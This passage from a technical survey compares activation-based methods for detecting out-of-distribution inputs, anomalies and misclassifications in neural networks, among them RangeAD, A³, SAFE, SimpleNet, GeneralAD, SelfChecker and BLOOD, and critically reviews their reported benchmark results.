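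ODIN also had the advantage of a pixel shift tuned on a fifth of each OOD set, which the SVM in this comparison did not use. The SVM's lead was narrower on a second CIFAR-10 network, VGG16, where it accepted 25.6% of TinyImageNet images as normal and ODIN accepted 32.96%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ODIN had a slightly lower FPR95 on TinyImageNet, but the SVM had the higher AUROC.

These tests favour an early layer. Abdelzad and colleagues shrank the TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures to CIFAR's size. Such resizing leaves artefacts that early layers are well suited to detecting, and Zhang and colleagues dropped resized sets because of them. The house numbers don't have that problem, but they look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. None of the tests used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 network, which would have kept the picture format the same and changed only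 the classes.

### Counting neurons outside their normal range

A simpler one-class detector needs no SVM at all. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, define a setting they call On-Model anomaly detection, in which the detector may use normal data and a network already trained for a related task. Their own method, RangeAD, runs normal data through the frozen network and records, for each neuron $i$, the range between a low quantile and a high quantile of its activation $a_i$. The anomaly score is the number of neurons that leave their range:

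$$s(x)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[a_i(x)\notin[Q_i(\sigma),\,Q_i(1-\sigma)]\big]$$

With $\sigma$ at 1%, each range leaves out 1% of normal values at each end, so a normal input should put about 2% of the neurons out of range on average, or 40 in a network with 2,000 monitored neurons. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 10% of the neurons, which would be 200 in this network.

On twelve tabular datasets, RangeAD's average AUROC was at least 0.79 with each of three network sizes. The best of the other detectors, an autoencoder, averaged 0.76. RangeAD scored a test set in about 2 milliseconds, not counting the forward pass that the network performs anyway, and the autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long. With an ImageNet classifier, and a mixture of astronomical pictures and optical illusions as the OOD set, the best version of RangeAD had an AUROC of 0.971 and the best competitor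 had 0.683. On the illusions alone, an isolation forest did slightly better than RangeAD (0.999 against 0.995).

Two problems weaken the image result. The comparison included only general-purpose anomaly detectors, not MSP or the other detectors that use a classifier. The normal test images came from both the training and test parts of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so the classifier had probably trained on many of them.

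Hinkamp and colleagues also ran RangeAD on untrained networks for tabular data. Its average AUROC was already higher than almost all the competitors', and training raised it further. Each neuron in the first layer of an untrained network computes a random weighted sum of the input columns, so much of the method's success must come from checking the data against many random combinations of them. This weakens the argument that the detector works because the network has learned the task, but it also means the method may remain useful when the task has little to do with the anomalies.

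RangeAD treats every neuron separately, so an input scores zero if each neuron stays within its usual range, even if no normal input produces that combination of activations. A one-class SVM can in principle reject such an input because it measures distance in all dimensions together.

### Generating abnormal inputs

The second approach turns the problem back into classification with two groups. Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020), in *A³*, use three networks. The target network, which performs some task other than anomaly detection, is trained on normal data and then frozen. The anomaly network produces artificial bad inputs. The alarm network reads the target's activations at all its hidden layers and outputs the probability that the input is abnormal. Only the alarm network learns to detect anomalies, and its loss has two parts:

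$$L=\text{BCE}\big(y,\,\hat y(x)\big)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}\big(1,\,\hat y(\bar x)\big)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from the supervised detectors, $x$ is a real example with label $y$, and $\bar x$ is an artificial example, always labeled 1 for "abnormal". The weight $\lambda$ was 1 throughout.

In most of the experiments, the anomaly network generates random noise, but the training data also include up to 100 labeled real anomalies, so the paper's strongest results are partly supervised. One experiment trains without real anomalies. Its anomaly network is a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. Adding strong noise to the code produces improbable versions of normal inputs. The target network is also an autoencoder, trained on six of the ten handwritten digits, and the other four digits serve as anomalies. The table gives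 AUROC. The baseline, DAGMM, is a detector that combines an autoencoder with a mixture of Gaussians and trains only on normal data.

| Normal digits | Abnormal digits in the test | A³ with 100 real anomalies | A³ with none | DAGMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6, 7 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 9 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 4 to 9 | 0 to 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

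The real anomalies used in training were always the two digits in the first row of each pair. When the test also included 8s and 9s, the version trained on real 6s and 7s fell to 0.88, while the version trained without real anomalies stayed at 0.95. This suggests that the real examples had narrowed the kinds of anomaly the detector caught, although the two versions also used different anomaly networks, which may explain some of the difference. When the normal digits were 4 to 9, artificial anomalies were a poor substitute for real ones. Sperl and colleagues expect further tuning to even out the results, but a designer with no real anomalies couldn't tell whether the artificial ones were working well or poorly.

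*Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection* (2021) builds on A³ by using adversarial autoencoders as the anomaly generators. In *End-to-End Convolutional Activation Anomaly Analysis for Anomaly Detection*, Kozłowski, Ponikowski and colleagues (2024) train the target and alarm networks together instead of freezing the target, and they use real labelled anomalies. Taking each CIFAR-10 class in turn as normal, they report an average AUROC of 0.919, against 0.872 for a method that trains on normal images only. The labels could account for that gap. On seven tabular datasets, where Kozłowski and colleagues ran the original A³ themselves, the two versions differed by less than 0.01.

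SAFE makes its negatives by altering real images slightly. Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *SAFE*, protect an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The steps are:

1. Freeze the object detector and run it on its own training images.
2. Make a perturbed copy of each image with the fast method, the one-step adversarial attack.
3. For each predicted box, cut the matching region out of the activations at four chosen layers, and pool and join the pieces into one vector. Use the same boxes for the clean and the perturbed image.
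4. Train a small three-layer network to tell clean vectors from perturbed ones.

In use, the small network scores every object the detector finds. Metzen and colleagues trained a similar classifier to catch adversarial images. Here, the perturbed images instead stand in for objects of unknown classes, which are absent from the small network's training data.

SAFE had an FPR95 of 20.1% with a ResNet-50 object detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and objects from OpenImages as the OOD set. The best competitor, VOS, which retrains the object detector using synthetic outliers, had an FPR95 of 51.3%. The best competitor that leaves the detector unchanged, a nearest-neighbour method, had 55.7%. On a driving dataset, SAFE had 16.0% and VOS had 35.5%.

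SAFE's results were mixed when the unfamiliar objects came from MS-COCO. Its FPR95 was 47.4%, almost the same as VOS's 47.5% and well below MSP's 71.0%. But its AUROC was 80.3%, lower than the 88.7% for VOS and the 83.5% for MSP, the simplest baseline. Switching to a RegNetX backbone raised SAFE's AUROC to 87.0%, still 2 points below VOS on the same backbone.

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed images helps with new objects, since the supervised detectors carried over poorly from one kind of bad input to another. Wilson and colleagues point to the four layers they read. Each combines a residual connection, which helps preserve differences between inputs, with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages from the training data and can produce unusually large values when the input doesn't match those averages. The choice of layers matters, since 16 layers picked at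 random from the rest gave an FPR95 of 66.1%. But the experiments don't show directly that a perturbed image of a dog and an unfamiliar object disturb these layers in the same way.

### Distorting features instead of images

A designer can alter the activations directly instead of altering images. *SimpleNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this to find defects in manufactured goods. It uses a frozen WideResNet50, trained on ImageNet, only to extract features, so the detector checks the goods rather than the network's own predictions.

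For each location in the image, SimpleNet joins activations from two middle stages of the network into a vector of 1,536 numbers. A single linear layer, the adaptor, adjusts this vector to suit industrial pictures. Adding random Gaussian noise to the adjusted vector $q$ gives a negative, $q^-$. A two-layer network $D$ then learns to give normal vectors a score above 0.5 and noisy ones a score below −0.5:

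$$\ell=\max\big(0,\ 0.5-D(q)\big)+\max\big(0,\ 0.5+D(q^-)\big)$$

Training adjusts the adaptor and $D$ together. At test time no noise is added, and the most abnormal location determines the score of the whole image.

The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.015 in each of the 1,536 dimensions, but the whole noise vector has a typical length of $0.015\times\sqrt{1536}$, or about 0.59. This length hardly varies because there are so many dimensions, so the negatives surround each normal vector in all directions at a nearly constant distance. To separate the negatives from the normal vectors, $D$ has to learn a boundary that fits closely around the normal data, much as a one-class SVM does.

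SimpleNet averaged an AUROC of 99.6% for recognising defective images on MVTec AD, a benchmark with 15 kinds of object and material. PatchCore, which stores normal features from the same frozen network and measures the distance to the nearest one, scored 99.1%. Liu and colleagues describe the difference as a 55.5% reduction in error, which is arithmetically right, but the absolute difference is only half a percentage point. SimpleNet was also nearly eight times as fast. On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as normal and the other nine as novel, it scored 86.5%, level with an earlier method.

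SimpleNet scores each location separately. It can find a scratch, but it may miss a normal-looking part in the wrong place, because the features there could be ordinary. *General AD* (Sträter, Salehi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing both the negatives and the classifier.

GeneralAD uses a frozen DINOv2, a vision transformer that divides an image into small square patches and outputs a feature vector for each. A 518-by-518-pixel image gives 1,369 patches. GeneralAD distorts the vectors by adding noise to all of them, adding noise to a random selection, or shuffling some of them between positions. For shuffling, it chooses patches that the transformer gives high attention weights, since these tend to be informative.

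GeneralAD trains only a discriminator, whose attention layer lets the score of each patch depend on the features of all the others. The discriminator also receives the position of every patch, and it learns to predict which patches were distorted. To score a whole image, GeneralAD averages the 10 highest patch scores if the designer expects small defects, or all 1,369 if the whole image might be abnormal.

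Shuffling comes close to training a consistency check directly, because it changes only the positions of the vectors. A classifier given one vector at a time, without its position, could not tell a shuffled image from a normal one, since both contain the same vectors. The discriminator can reduce its loss only by learning which features belong in which places and alongside which others. The alarm network in A³ also takes many activations as input, and from several layers, but its artificial inputs may change individual activations enough for it to detect them without learning how the activations relate.

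The discriminator might learn to spot shuffled patches without learning much about how objects are put together. Transformer features can carry traces of a patch's original position, which the discriminator could compare with the position it receives. Real images with misplaced parts contain no such mismatch. GeneralAD also tests consistency between locations within one layer, rather than whether an early layer and a late one indicate the same class.

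With the base-sized DINOv2 as the frozen network for both methods, GeneralAD scored 99.1% on one-class CIFAR-10 and SimpleNet scored 83.7%. On MVTec LOCO, which includes misplaced parts as well as physical damage, GeneralAD scored 84.7% and SimpleNet scored 81.7%. But GeneralAD depends heavily on DINOv2. When an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, replaced it, GeneralAD's AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 99.2% to 83.8%, while SimpleNet scored 93.3% with the same network.

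### How the negatives shape what the detector catches

The size of the distortion determines how strict the detector is. In SimpleNet, large noise puts the negatives far from the normal data, so the boundary is loose and subtle defects fall inside it. Very small noise makes training unstable, and the classifier rejects normal features it wasn't trained on. In SAFE, if the pixel changes are too faint, the small network can't tell the two groups apart, and if they are too strong, they destroy the image's content and the detector gets worse at recognising unfamiliar objects. Wilson and colleagues found that a step size between 4 and 8 worked well for the ResNet-50 version on every pair of datasets, though they used 1 for RegNetX.

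The kind of distortion matters at least as much. Sträter and colleagues trained the large version of GeneralAD with different distortions and measured the AUROC on four benchmarks:

| Distortion | CIFAR-10 (new classes) | Aircraft (similar models) | MVTec AD (small defects) | MVTec LOCO (defects and misplaced parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all patches | 99.3 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 84.1 |
| Noise on random patches | 96.6 | 94.3 | 99.2 | 83.8 |
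| Noise on random patches, plus shuffling | 93.6 | 74.5 | 99.0 | 84.9 |

Shuffling helped only on the benchmark with misplaced parts, where it added 1.1 points. It lowered performance by almost 20 points on the aircraft pictures, where one type of aircraft is normal and similar types are abnormal. A likely reason is that all aircraft have their wings, tail and engines in much the same arrangement, so a detector trained to detect disturbed arrangements does not flag an unfamiliar type of aircraft.

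The table also shows that shuffling can't explain GeneralAD's large lead over SimpleNet on CIFAR-10, since its best result there came from noise alone. Sträter and colleagues credit the discriminator's ability to consider all the patches together. That is plausible, but GeneralAD also averages the scores of all patches on CIFAR-10, whereas SimpleNet takes the highest one. Averaging should suit cases where the whole object is unfamiliar, because it is less sensitive to one odd patch in a normal picture. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the attention layer.

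These results weaken the claim that such detectors need no bad examples. Liu and colleagues report that their noise level was the best of those they tried on MVTec AD, and judging which was best requires defective images. Wilson and colleagues used unfamiliar objects to measure the effect of the step size. GeneralAD changes its distortion and the number of patches in the final average according to the kind of anomaly in the benchmark. The designer therefore knows what to prepare for, even though the training set contains no real anomalies. Someone who can't say whether to expect scratches, misplaced parts or entirely new objects would have to guess which row of the table to use, and for the aircraft pictures the wrong row would lower the AUROC from 94.6% to 74.5%.

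## Checking whether layers agree with each other and with the prediction

A consistency check can help only if a network's inner layers sometimes contain evidence for the right class when the prediction is wrong. Kaya, Hong and Dumitraș (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, found that in many of an image classifier's errors, the right class was readable from the activations partway through the network but no longer at the end.

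### Right answers that disappear

Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers to each frozen network, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier pools one layer's activations and passes them through a single layer of weights, which the researchers trained on the network's own training images.

Their VGG-16 misclassified 41% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For 16% of the test images, or about two-fifths of the errors, at least one internal classifier was correct. Across all their networks and datasets, this share of the errors was as high as about half. They suggest that such images contain confusing details. In one image, the first internal classifier responded to the general shape of a banana and labelled it correctly, while the final layer responded to the exposed top of the fruit and labelled it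 ice cream.

The same pattern appeared in a network with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training. A small white square in the corner of a picture made this CIFAR-10 network predict "dog" almost every time. With the square present, the fourth internal classifier was right on 87% of images, the fifth on 76%, the sixth on 38% and the network itself on 12%. The fault took effect mostly in the last layers, so comparing the network's prediction with those of earlier classifiers could expose it.

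However, disagreement is also common when the network is right. On Tiny ImageNet, the first internal classifier was right on 24% of the test images, including 3% that VGG-16 got wrong. VGG-16 was right on 59%, so on 38% of the images it was right and its first internal classifier was wrong. A detector that flagged every disagreement would therefore raise false alarms on nearly two-thirds of the images VGG-16 classified correctly, which is too many to be useful.

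Kaya and colleagues therefore measure the amount of disagreement, with what they call a confusion score:

$$C(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\lVert F_{\text{final}}(x)-F_i(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from internal classifier $i$, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. Each term is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. After rescaling, VGG-16's average confusion score was −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. 5.5% of the errors had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 24% had a higher softmax confidence than the average correct prediction. This favours the confusion score, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the two thresholds may flag different shares of correct predictions.

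### SelfChecker step by step

In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) turned this finding into a detector called SelfChecker. It estimates where the training images of each class fall in each layer's activation space, rather than training a classifier at each layer.

1. Run the training images through the frozen network and save every layer's activations. Average each activation grid to one number, and drop the neurons whose values barely vary.
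2. For every combination of layer and class, estimate the density of the training images' activations.
3. For a new image, compute the density of its activations under each class at each layer. The class with the highest density is the layer's inferred class.
4. Using validation images, choose which layers to consult for each class that the network might predict.
5. In use, find the share of the chosen layers whose inferred class matches the prediction. Raise a provisional alarm if the share is too low.
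6. Make a second count, using other sets of layers, to confirm or reverse that decision.

The method in step 2 is kernel density estimation. It places a small bell curve on each training value and averages the curves. For a single neuron with training values $v_1,\dots,v_m$, the density at a new value $v$ is:

$$\hat f(v)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{v-v_i}{h}\right)$$

$K$ is the bell curve and $h$ is its width. Suppose a neuron outputs 2, 3 and 4 for three training images of dogs, and 7, 8 and 9 for three of cats. If it outputs 4.5 for a new image, that value lies under the dogs' curves, so the inferred class is "dog". SelfChecker does the same with all of a layer's remaining neurons together.

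In step 4, SelfChecker tries every possible set of layers for each predicted class and keeps the one whose alarms have the highest F1 score on the validation images. F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ counts correct alarms, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed errors. A network with 20 layers has 1,048,575 possible sets. For a VGG-16 trained on pictures of clothing, and without step 6, the chosen layers caught 50.7% of errors, compared with 33.4% for all the layers and 44.8% for random sets of the same size. However, using all the layers produced fewer false alarms than using the chosen ones (2.5% against 3.5%).

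The share in step 5 is:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{chosen layers whose inferred class is the prediction}}{\text{all chosen layers}}$$

Suppose the network predicts "cat", and the search picked seven layers for that prediction. Their inferred classes, from first to last, are dog, dog, cat, dog, dog, cat and cat. Three of the seven agree with the network, so $\delta=3/7\approx0.43$. This is below 0.5, so SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm. If one more layer had implied "cat", $\delta$ would have been 0.57 and SelfChecker would not have raised one. The algorithm also treats ties as alarms, although the definition in the text requires $\delta$ to be below 0.5.

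The second count produces an alternative prediction, which Xiao and colleagues call advice. It weights each candidate class by how often validation images of that class led to the same prediction and the same provisional decision. If the network predicted "cat" and the first count raised an alarm, SelfChecker cancels the alarm when the advice is also "cat", but keeps it and suggests "dog" when the advice is "dog". The second count can also raise an alarm where the first didn't. For a ResNet-20 trained on clothing pictures, adding the second count reduced false alarms from 323 to 91 and correct alarms only from 402 to 376.

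The advice itself was less useful. Following it raised accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on average on datasets with ten classes, but lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. Correcting an error is harder than detecting one because the layers' activations must identify the right class, not just show that the network's answer is wrong.

### How many alarms are correct

Across ten combinations of network and dataset, SelfChecker raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. Dissector, which trains extra classifiers on inner layers, caught almost as many errors (60.13%) but flagged 7.7% of correct predictions. ConfidNet, which trains a network on late features to estimate the probability of the true class, caught 54.30% of errors and flagged 4.0% of correct predictions. SelfChecker took about 35 milliseconds per image on average, compared with roughly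 one millisecond for ConfidNet.

An operator needs to know how many of the alarms are correct, which also depends on how often the network is wrong. If $q$ is the share of wrong predictions, the share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{0.6056\,q}{0.6056\,q+0.0204\,(1-q)}$$

For 10,000 predictions this gives:

| Predictions that are wrong | Errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
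|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 303 | 194 | 61% |
| 1% | 100 | 61 | 202 | 23% |

At an error rate of 1%, more than three-quarters of SelfChecker's alarms are false, even though it flags only 2% of correct predictions. In both cases, it misses about 40% of the errors.

This calculation assumes that the average rates apply to any network, but SelfChecker's false-alarm rate tended to be lower for more accurate networks. A small digit classifier misclassified 0.64% of its test images, and SelfChecker flagged 0.23% of its correct predictions. Those rates work out to 40 correct alarms out of 63. On CIFAR-100, where the networks were wrong about a third of the time, SelfChecker flagged around 7% of correct predictions. An operator should measure both rates on their own network.

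The comparison also lacks the simplest baseline, MSP, so it doesn't show that checking the layers is better than checking the confidence. Xiao and colleagues argue against softmax confidence because 75% of a CIFAR-10 network's wrong predictions had a probability above 70%. But inflated confidence can still rank inputs well, as it did with digits and random noise.

### Errors are not the same as unfamiliar inputs

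SelfChecker assumes that its training and validation images come from a distribution similar to that of the images it will check in use. Its main experiments satisfy this assumption by using each dataset's ordinary test images, so the 60.56% figure measures error detection and provides little evidence about OOD detection. Xiao and colleagues consider the two complementary and suggest that an OOD detector could check the input before SelfChecker checks the prediction. They tested these classifiers on shifted images only in a preliminary experiment with slight random noise, where SelfChecker did about as well as on the original images.

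SelfChecker also ignores how low the densities are, which would help it detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an airplane's activations at some layer have a density of $10^{-40}$ under "cat" and $10^{-45}$ under "dog", both far below the density of any training image. SelfChecker still infers "cat" at that layer, because it compares the classes only with each other. The airplane triggers an alarm if different layers infer different classes, but not just because it resembles neither class. Xiao and colleagues made an exception when they compared SelfChecker with SelfOracle, an input-level detector, on two steering networks that output an angle instead of a class. There they used low density itself as the warning, so that version tests whether an input resembles the training data.

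In the 2022 paper *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues present an extension, SelfChecker++, which they claim relaxes the assumption about similar data. They report that it raises alarms on average for 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones when detecting what they call unintended anomalies, which are again errors on the ordinary test sets. The alarm rule is the same as before, and the averages changed only because the extension added two combinations of network and dataset. On one of these, a small CIFAR-100 network with 44% accuracy, SelfChecker++ flagged almost half of the correct predictions. They did not test the extension on new classes.

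The agreement check did fairly well on adversarial images. Across four attack methods, SelfChecker++ raised alarms on 70.09% of the adversarial images and 4.05% of the others. Its detection rate ranged from 40% for PGD on handwritten digits to 85% for the ADAPT attack on clothing. Dissector, at thresholds chosen on validation images, caught about 35% of the adversarial images. These figures also count ordinary misclassified test images as adversarial.

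SelfChecker++ mainly differs from the original SelfChecker in what it does after an alarm. It uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce images like those in the training set, and searches for the image this network can produce that is closest to the suspicious one. It then gives that image to the classifier. On mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images, accuracy was 48.7% without any advice, 51.2% with the original SelfChecker's advice and 69.6% with SelfChecker++. Replacing every image, including those that raised no alarm, gave only 55.3%, because the replacement also removes details that the classifier needs. The agreement check was therefore useful for deciding which images to repair, but that is a different task from recognising an image that belongs to none of the classes.

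### Neighbours, correlations and successive layers

Other detectors define agreement differently, and some of them keep the information about resemblance that SelfChecker discards.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look up the $k$ training examples closest to the new input at every layer and collect their labels. If $\Omega_l(x)$ is the list of labels found at layer $l$, the evidence against class $j$ is the number of neighbours from other classes:

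$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_l \left|\{\,y\in\Omega_l(x): y\neq j\,\}\right|$$

To interpret this number, the method also computes it for a separate set of labelled calibration examples, using each example's true class. The support for class $j$ is the share of calibration examples with at least as much evidence against their true class as the input has against class $j$. The method predicts the class with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

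Suppose the detector looks up five neighbours at each of four layers. If 12 of the 20 neighbours are not dogs, then $\alpha(x,\text{dog})=12$. If only 3% of the calibration examples have 12 or more neighbours from the wrong classes, the support for "dog" is 0.03. If those 12 neighbours were all cats, $\alpha(x,\text{cat})$ would be 8, and the support for "cat" would probably be low as well. Credibility would then be low, indicating that the input fits neither class well.

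The score counts only the neighbours' labels, so an airplane whose 20 nearest neighbours are all cats gets the highest possible credibility, however far away those cats are. Xiao and colleagues also object that finding nearest neighbours takes a lot of computation for large datasets and complex networks.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, check whether the features at each layer occur together in the way the predicted class requires. Let $F_l$ be a table with one row for each channel of layer $l$ and one column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix of order $p$ is:

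$$G_l^p=\left(F_l^p\,(F_l^p)^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

The powers apply to each entry separately. An entry of the matrix is large if two channels are strongly active at the same positions, and higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations. For each class, the detector records the lowest and highest value of every entry over the training images. It then compares a new image with the ranges for the class that the network predicts. An entry $g$ with a recorded range from $a$ to $b$ adds the following deviation:

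$$d(g)=\begin{cases}0 & a\le g\le b\\ (a-g)/|a| & g<a\\ (g-b)/|b| & g>b\end{cases}$$

If the value for a pair of channels ranges from 2 to 8 across training images of dogs, and a new image classified as a dog gives 10, the deviation is $(10-8)/8=0.25$. The detector adds up the deviations at each layer, divides each sum by its average on validation images so that no layer dominates, and adds the results.

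This is a form of agreement because the ranges depend on the final prediction. A picture with cat-like correlations can pass if the network predicts "cat" and fail if it predicts "dog". Unlike SelfChecker's inferred class, the deviation also grows as the input moves further from the training data. RangeAD similarly counts neurons outside their normal range, but this method can also detect an unusual combination of channels that are each within their normal range. However, it checks channels only in pairs, and a single extreme training image can permanently widen a range.

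Network invariant checking, or NIC, compares successive layers directly. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) designed it to detect adversarial inputs using normal examples only. At each layer they fit a one-class model to the activations, which is an ordinary resemblance test. They also train a small classifier $g_l$ on each layer's activations while the network stays frozen. For every pair of successive layers, a second one-class model $s_l$ then learns which pairs of outputs are normal:

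$$r_l(x)=s_l\big(g_l(x),\,g_{l+1}(x)\big)$$

NIC combines these scores with those of the single-layer models to make its decision. Suppose the classifier at one layer gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the classifier at the next gives it 0.1. Either output would be normal on its own, since many training images are clearly dogs and many are clearly not. But if the outputs for training images rarely change this abruptly between those two layers, NIC treats the pair as abnormal. If they often go from uncertain to confident there, NIC accepts that change. This fits Kaya and colleagues' finding that early layers often disagree with a correct prediction.

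### Smoothness between layers

BLOOD compares layers without assigning classes to them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) base the method on the hypothesis that training makes the transitions between one layer's features and the next smooth, but only for inputs like those in the training set. A transition is smooth if a small change in the activations at one layer causes only a small change at the next.

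If $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and $f_{l+1}$ is the function that turns it into the next list, the score is:

$$\phi_l(x)=\lVert J_l(h_l)\rVert_F^2=\sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial (f_{l+1})_i}{\partial (h_l)_j}\right)^2$$

$J_l$ is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. A high score means a rough transition and counts as a sign of OOD data. Calculating the whole table is slow, so BLOOD draws two lists of random numbers, $v$ and $w$, with mean zero and variance one, and computes $(w^{\top}J_lv)^2$. Expanding this gives the square of every entry in the table, plus products of different entries. The products average to zero, so the average over many draws approaches the sum of the squared entries, which is $\phi_l$. Jelenić and colleagues used 50 draws.

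BLOOD needs the network's weights but no training data, so it works on a downloaded model whose training set is secret. Jelenić and colleagues tested it on two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which they had fine-tuned for eight text classification tasks, using sentences from a large general collection as the OOD inputs. The version of BLOOD that uses only the last transition had a higher AUROC than MSP in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but a lower AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance in 15 of them. The Mahalanobis distance is a resemblance test that needs training data. It measures how far the activations are from the nearest class centre relative to the normal spread. On this evidence, a designer who has the training data has little reason to choose BLOOD.

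Jelenić and colleagues offer the explanation that fine-tuning mostly changes how a network processes inputs like those it trains on. In ELECTRA's last layer, fine-tuning moved the activations of normal texts further than those of OOD texts in 76% to 99% of random pairs, depending on the task. The normal region became smoother, while the rest stayed as rough as before. But on the four more complex tasks, RoBERTa's OOD activations moved at least as much as its normal ones, and training seems to have made the OOD region rougher.

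If this account is right, BLOOD should do worse on easy tasks, because a network can learn them without disturbing the OOD region. To test this, the researchers reduced three tasks to two classes each. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for ELECTRA.

| Task | BLOOD, all classes | BLOOD, two classes | MSP, all classes | MSP, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 96.7 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 93.2 |
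| Product reviews | 91.7 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 96.2 |
| Film genres | 90.6 | 91.4 | 73.8 | 88.0 |

With ELECTRA, BLOOD fell sharply on patents but hardly changed on the other two tasks, so the prediction holds clearly in only one case. With RoBERTa, it fell by 10 points on patents, 5 on reviews and less than 1 on film genres. MSP improved every time, probably because tasks with two classes contain fewer ambiguous normal texts.

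Whether BLOOD outperforms MSP also depends on the type of shift. When the OOD texts came from newsgroups on topics absent from training, RoBERTa's AUROC was 61.6% with BLOOD and 69.5% with MSP. When a classifier of film reviews was given restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, BLOOD scored 62.7% and MSP 54.3%. ELECTRA's MSP score on the Yelp texts was 43.0%, worse than chance, because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues, which made the classifier more confident. BLOOD is therefore more useful for detecting a new source of text in a familiar task than for detecting new classes, although none of its scores here is high.

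### Can abnormal inputs be both more and less sensitive?

BLOOD treats high sensitivity as a sign that an input is OOD, whereas an informal forum experiment by dkirmani, based on cosine similarity, treats low sensitivity to small nudges as the sign. The two seem to contradict each other, since BLOOD's score also measures sensitivity to nudges. If a random nudge $v$ has independent components with mean zero and variance one, the average of $\lVert J_lv\rVert^2$ is exactly $\lVert J_l\rVert_F^2$.

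But cosine similarity measures a different kind of change. It compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. If a nudge adds a small change $\Delta$ to an output $y$, at right angles to it, then:

$$\cos(y,\,y+\Delta)\approx1-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{2\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

Cosine similarity depends on the size of the change relative to the size of the output, while BLOOD depends on the absolute change. Suppose the same nudge changes a normal input's output, which has length 10, by 1 and an abnormal input's output, which has length 40, by 2. The abnormal input is more sensitive by BLOOD's measure, because its squared change is four times as large, but less sensitive by cosine similarity, which is 0.9988 for the abnormal input and 0.9950 for the normal one.

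The example works only because the abnormal output is so much longer. If the outputs had the same length, both measures would rank the same input as more sensitive. The location of the nudge also matters, because BLOOD measures a single transition, whereas a nudge near the start of the network passes through many layers, some of which may shrink its effect. In networks that use the common ReLU function, a neuron that is switched off doesn't respond to small nudges, so an unfamiliar input that switches off many neurons could look very stable.

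Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered input images slightly and measured how stable the prediction was. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, low stability identified house numbers with an AUROC of 0.841 and CIFAR-100 images with 0.844. Predictions were therefore usually more sensitive to small changes when the image was unfamiliar. This fits BLOOD's assumption better than dkirmani's, although changes to activations may not have the same effect as changes to pixels.

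Their results also include clear exceptions. A barely trained classifier gave its chosen class an average probability of only 0.255, yet its predictions were about as stable as those of a fully trained one. This stability reflected how little the classifier had learned. An attacker who knew about the stability test could also alter images so that predictions on them were more stable than on ordinary images.

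So the two measures needn't conflict, but out-of-distribution inputs don't consistently raise or lower sensitivity. A designer could measure the usual range of sensitivity on normal inputs and flag values on either side of it. This avoids guessing the direction, but each threshold must be looser than a one-sided threshold to keep the same number of false alarms.

### Does agreement add anything to confidence?

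An agreement check takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile only if it detects problems that can't already be detected from the softmax output. Kalita and Singh examine this question for perturbation consistency, the stability of a prediction when the input changes. Their argument also applies to layers with one adjustment, though they don't compare layers themselves.

They make six mild alterations to each image: a rotation of two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. If $S$ is the share of altered images that keep the original prediction, and $D$ is the average change in the top probability, the consistency score is:

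$$C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D)$$

On clean images, this score was worse than MSP at detecting errors. Across 16 frozen convolutional networks with newly trained final layers, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for MSP. The gap was smaller across 14 networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10, where the score averaged 0.904 and MSP 0.920. For the frozen networks, computing the score took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction.

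The explanation starts with the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the two highest logits. An alteration can change the predicted class only if it closes that gap, which requires:

$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

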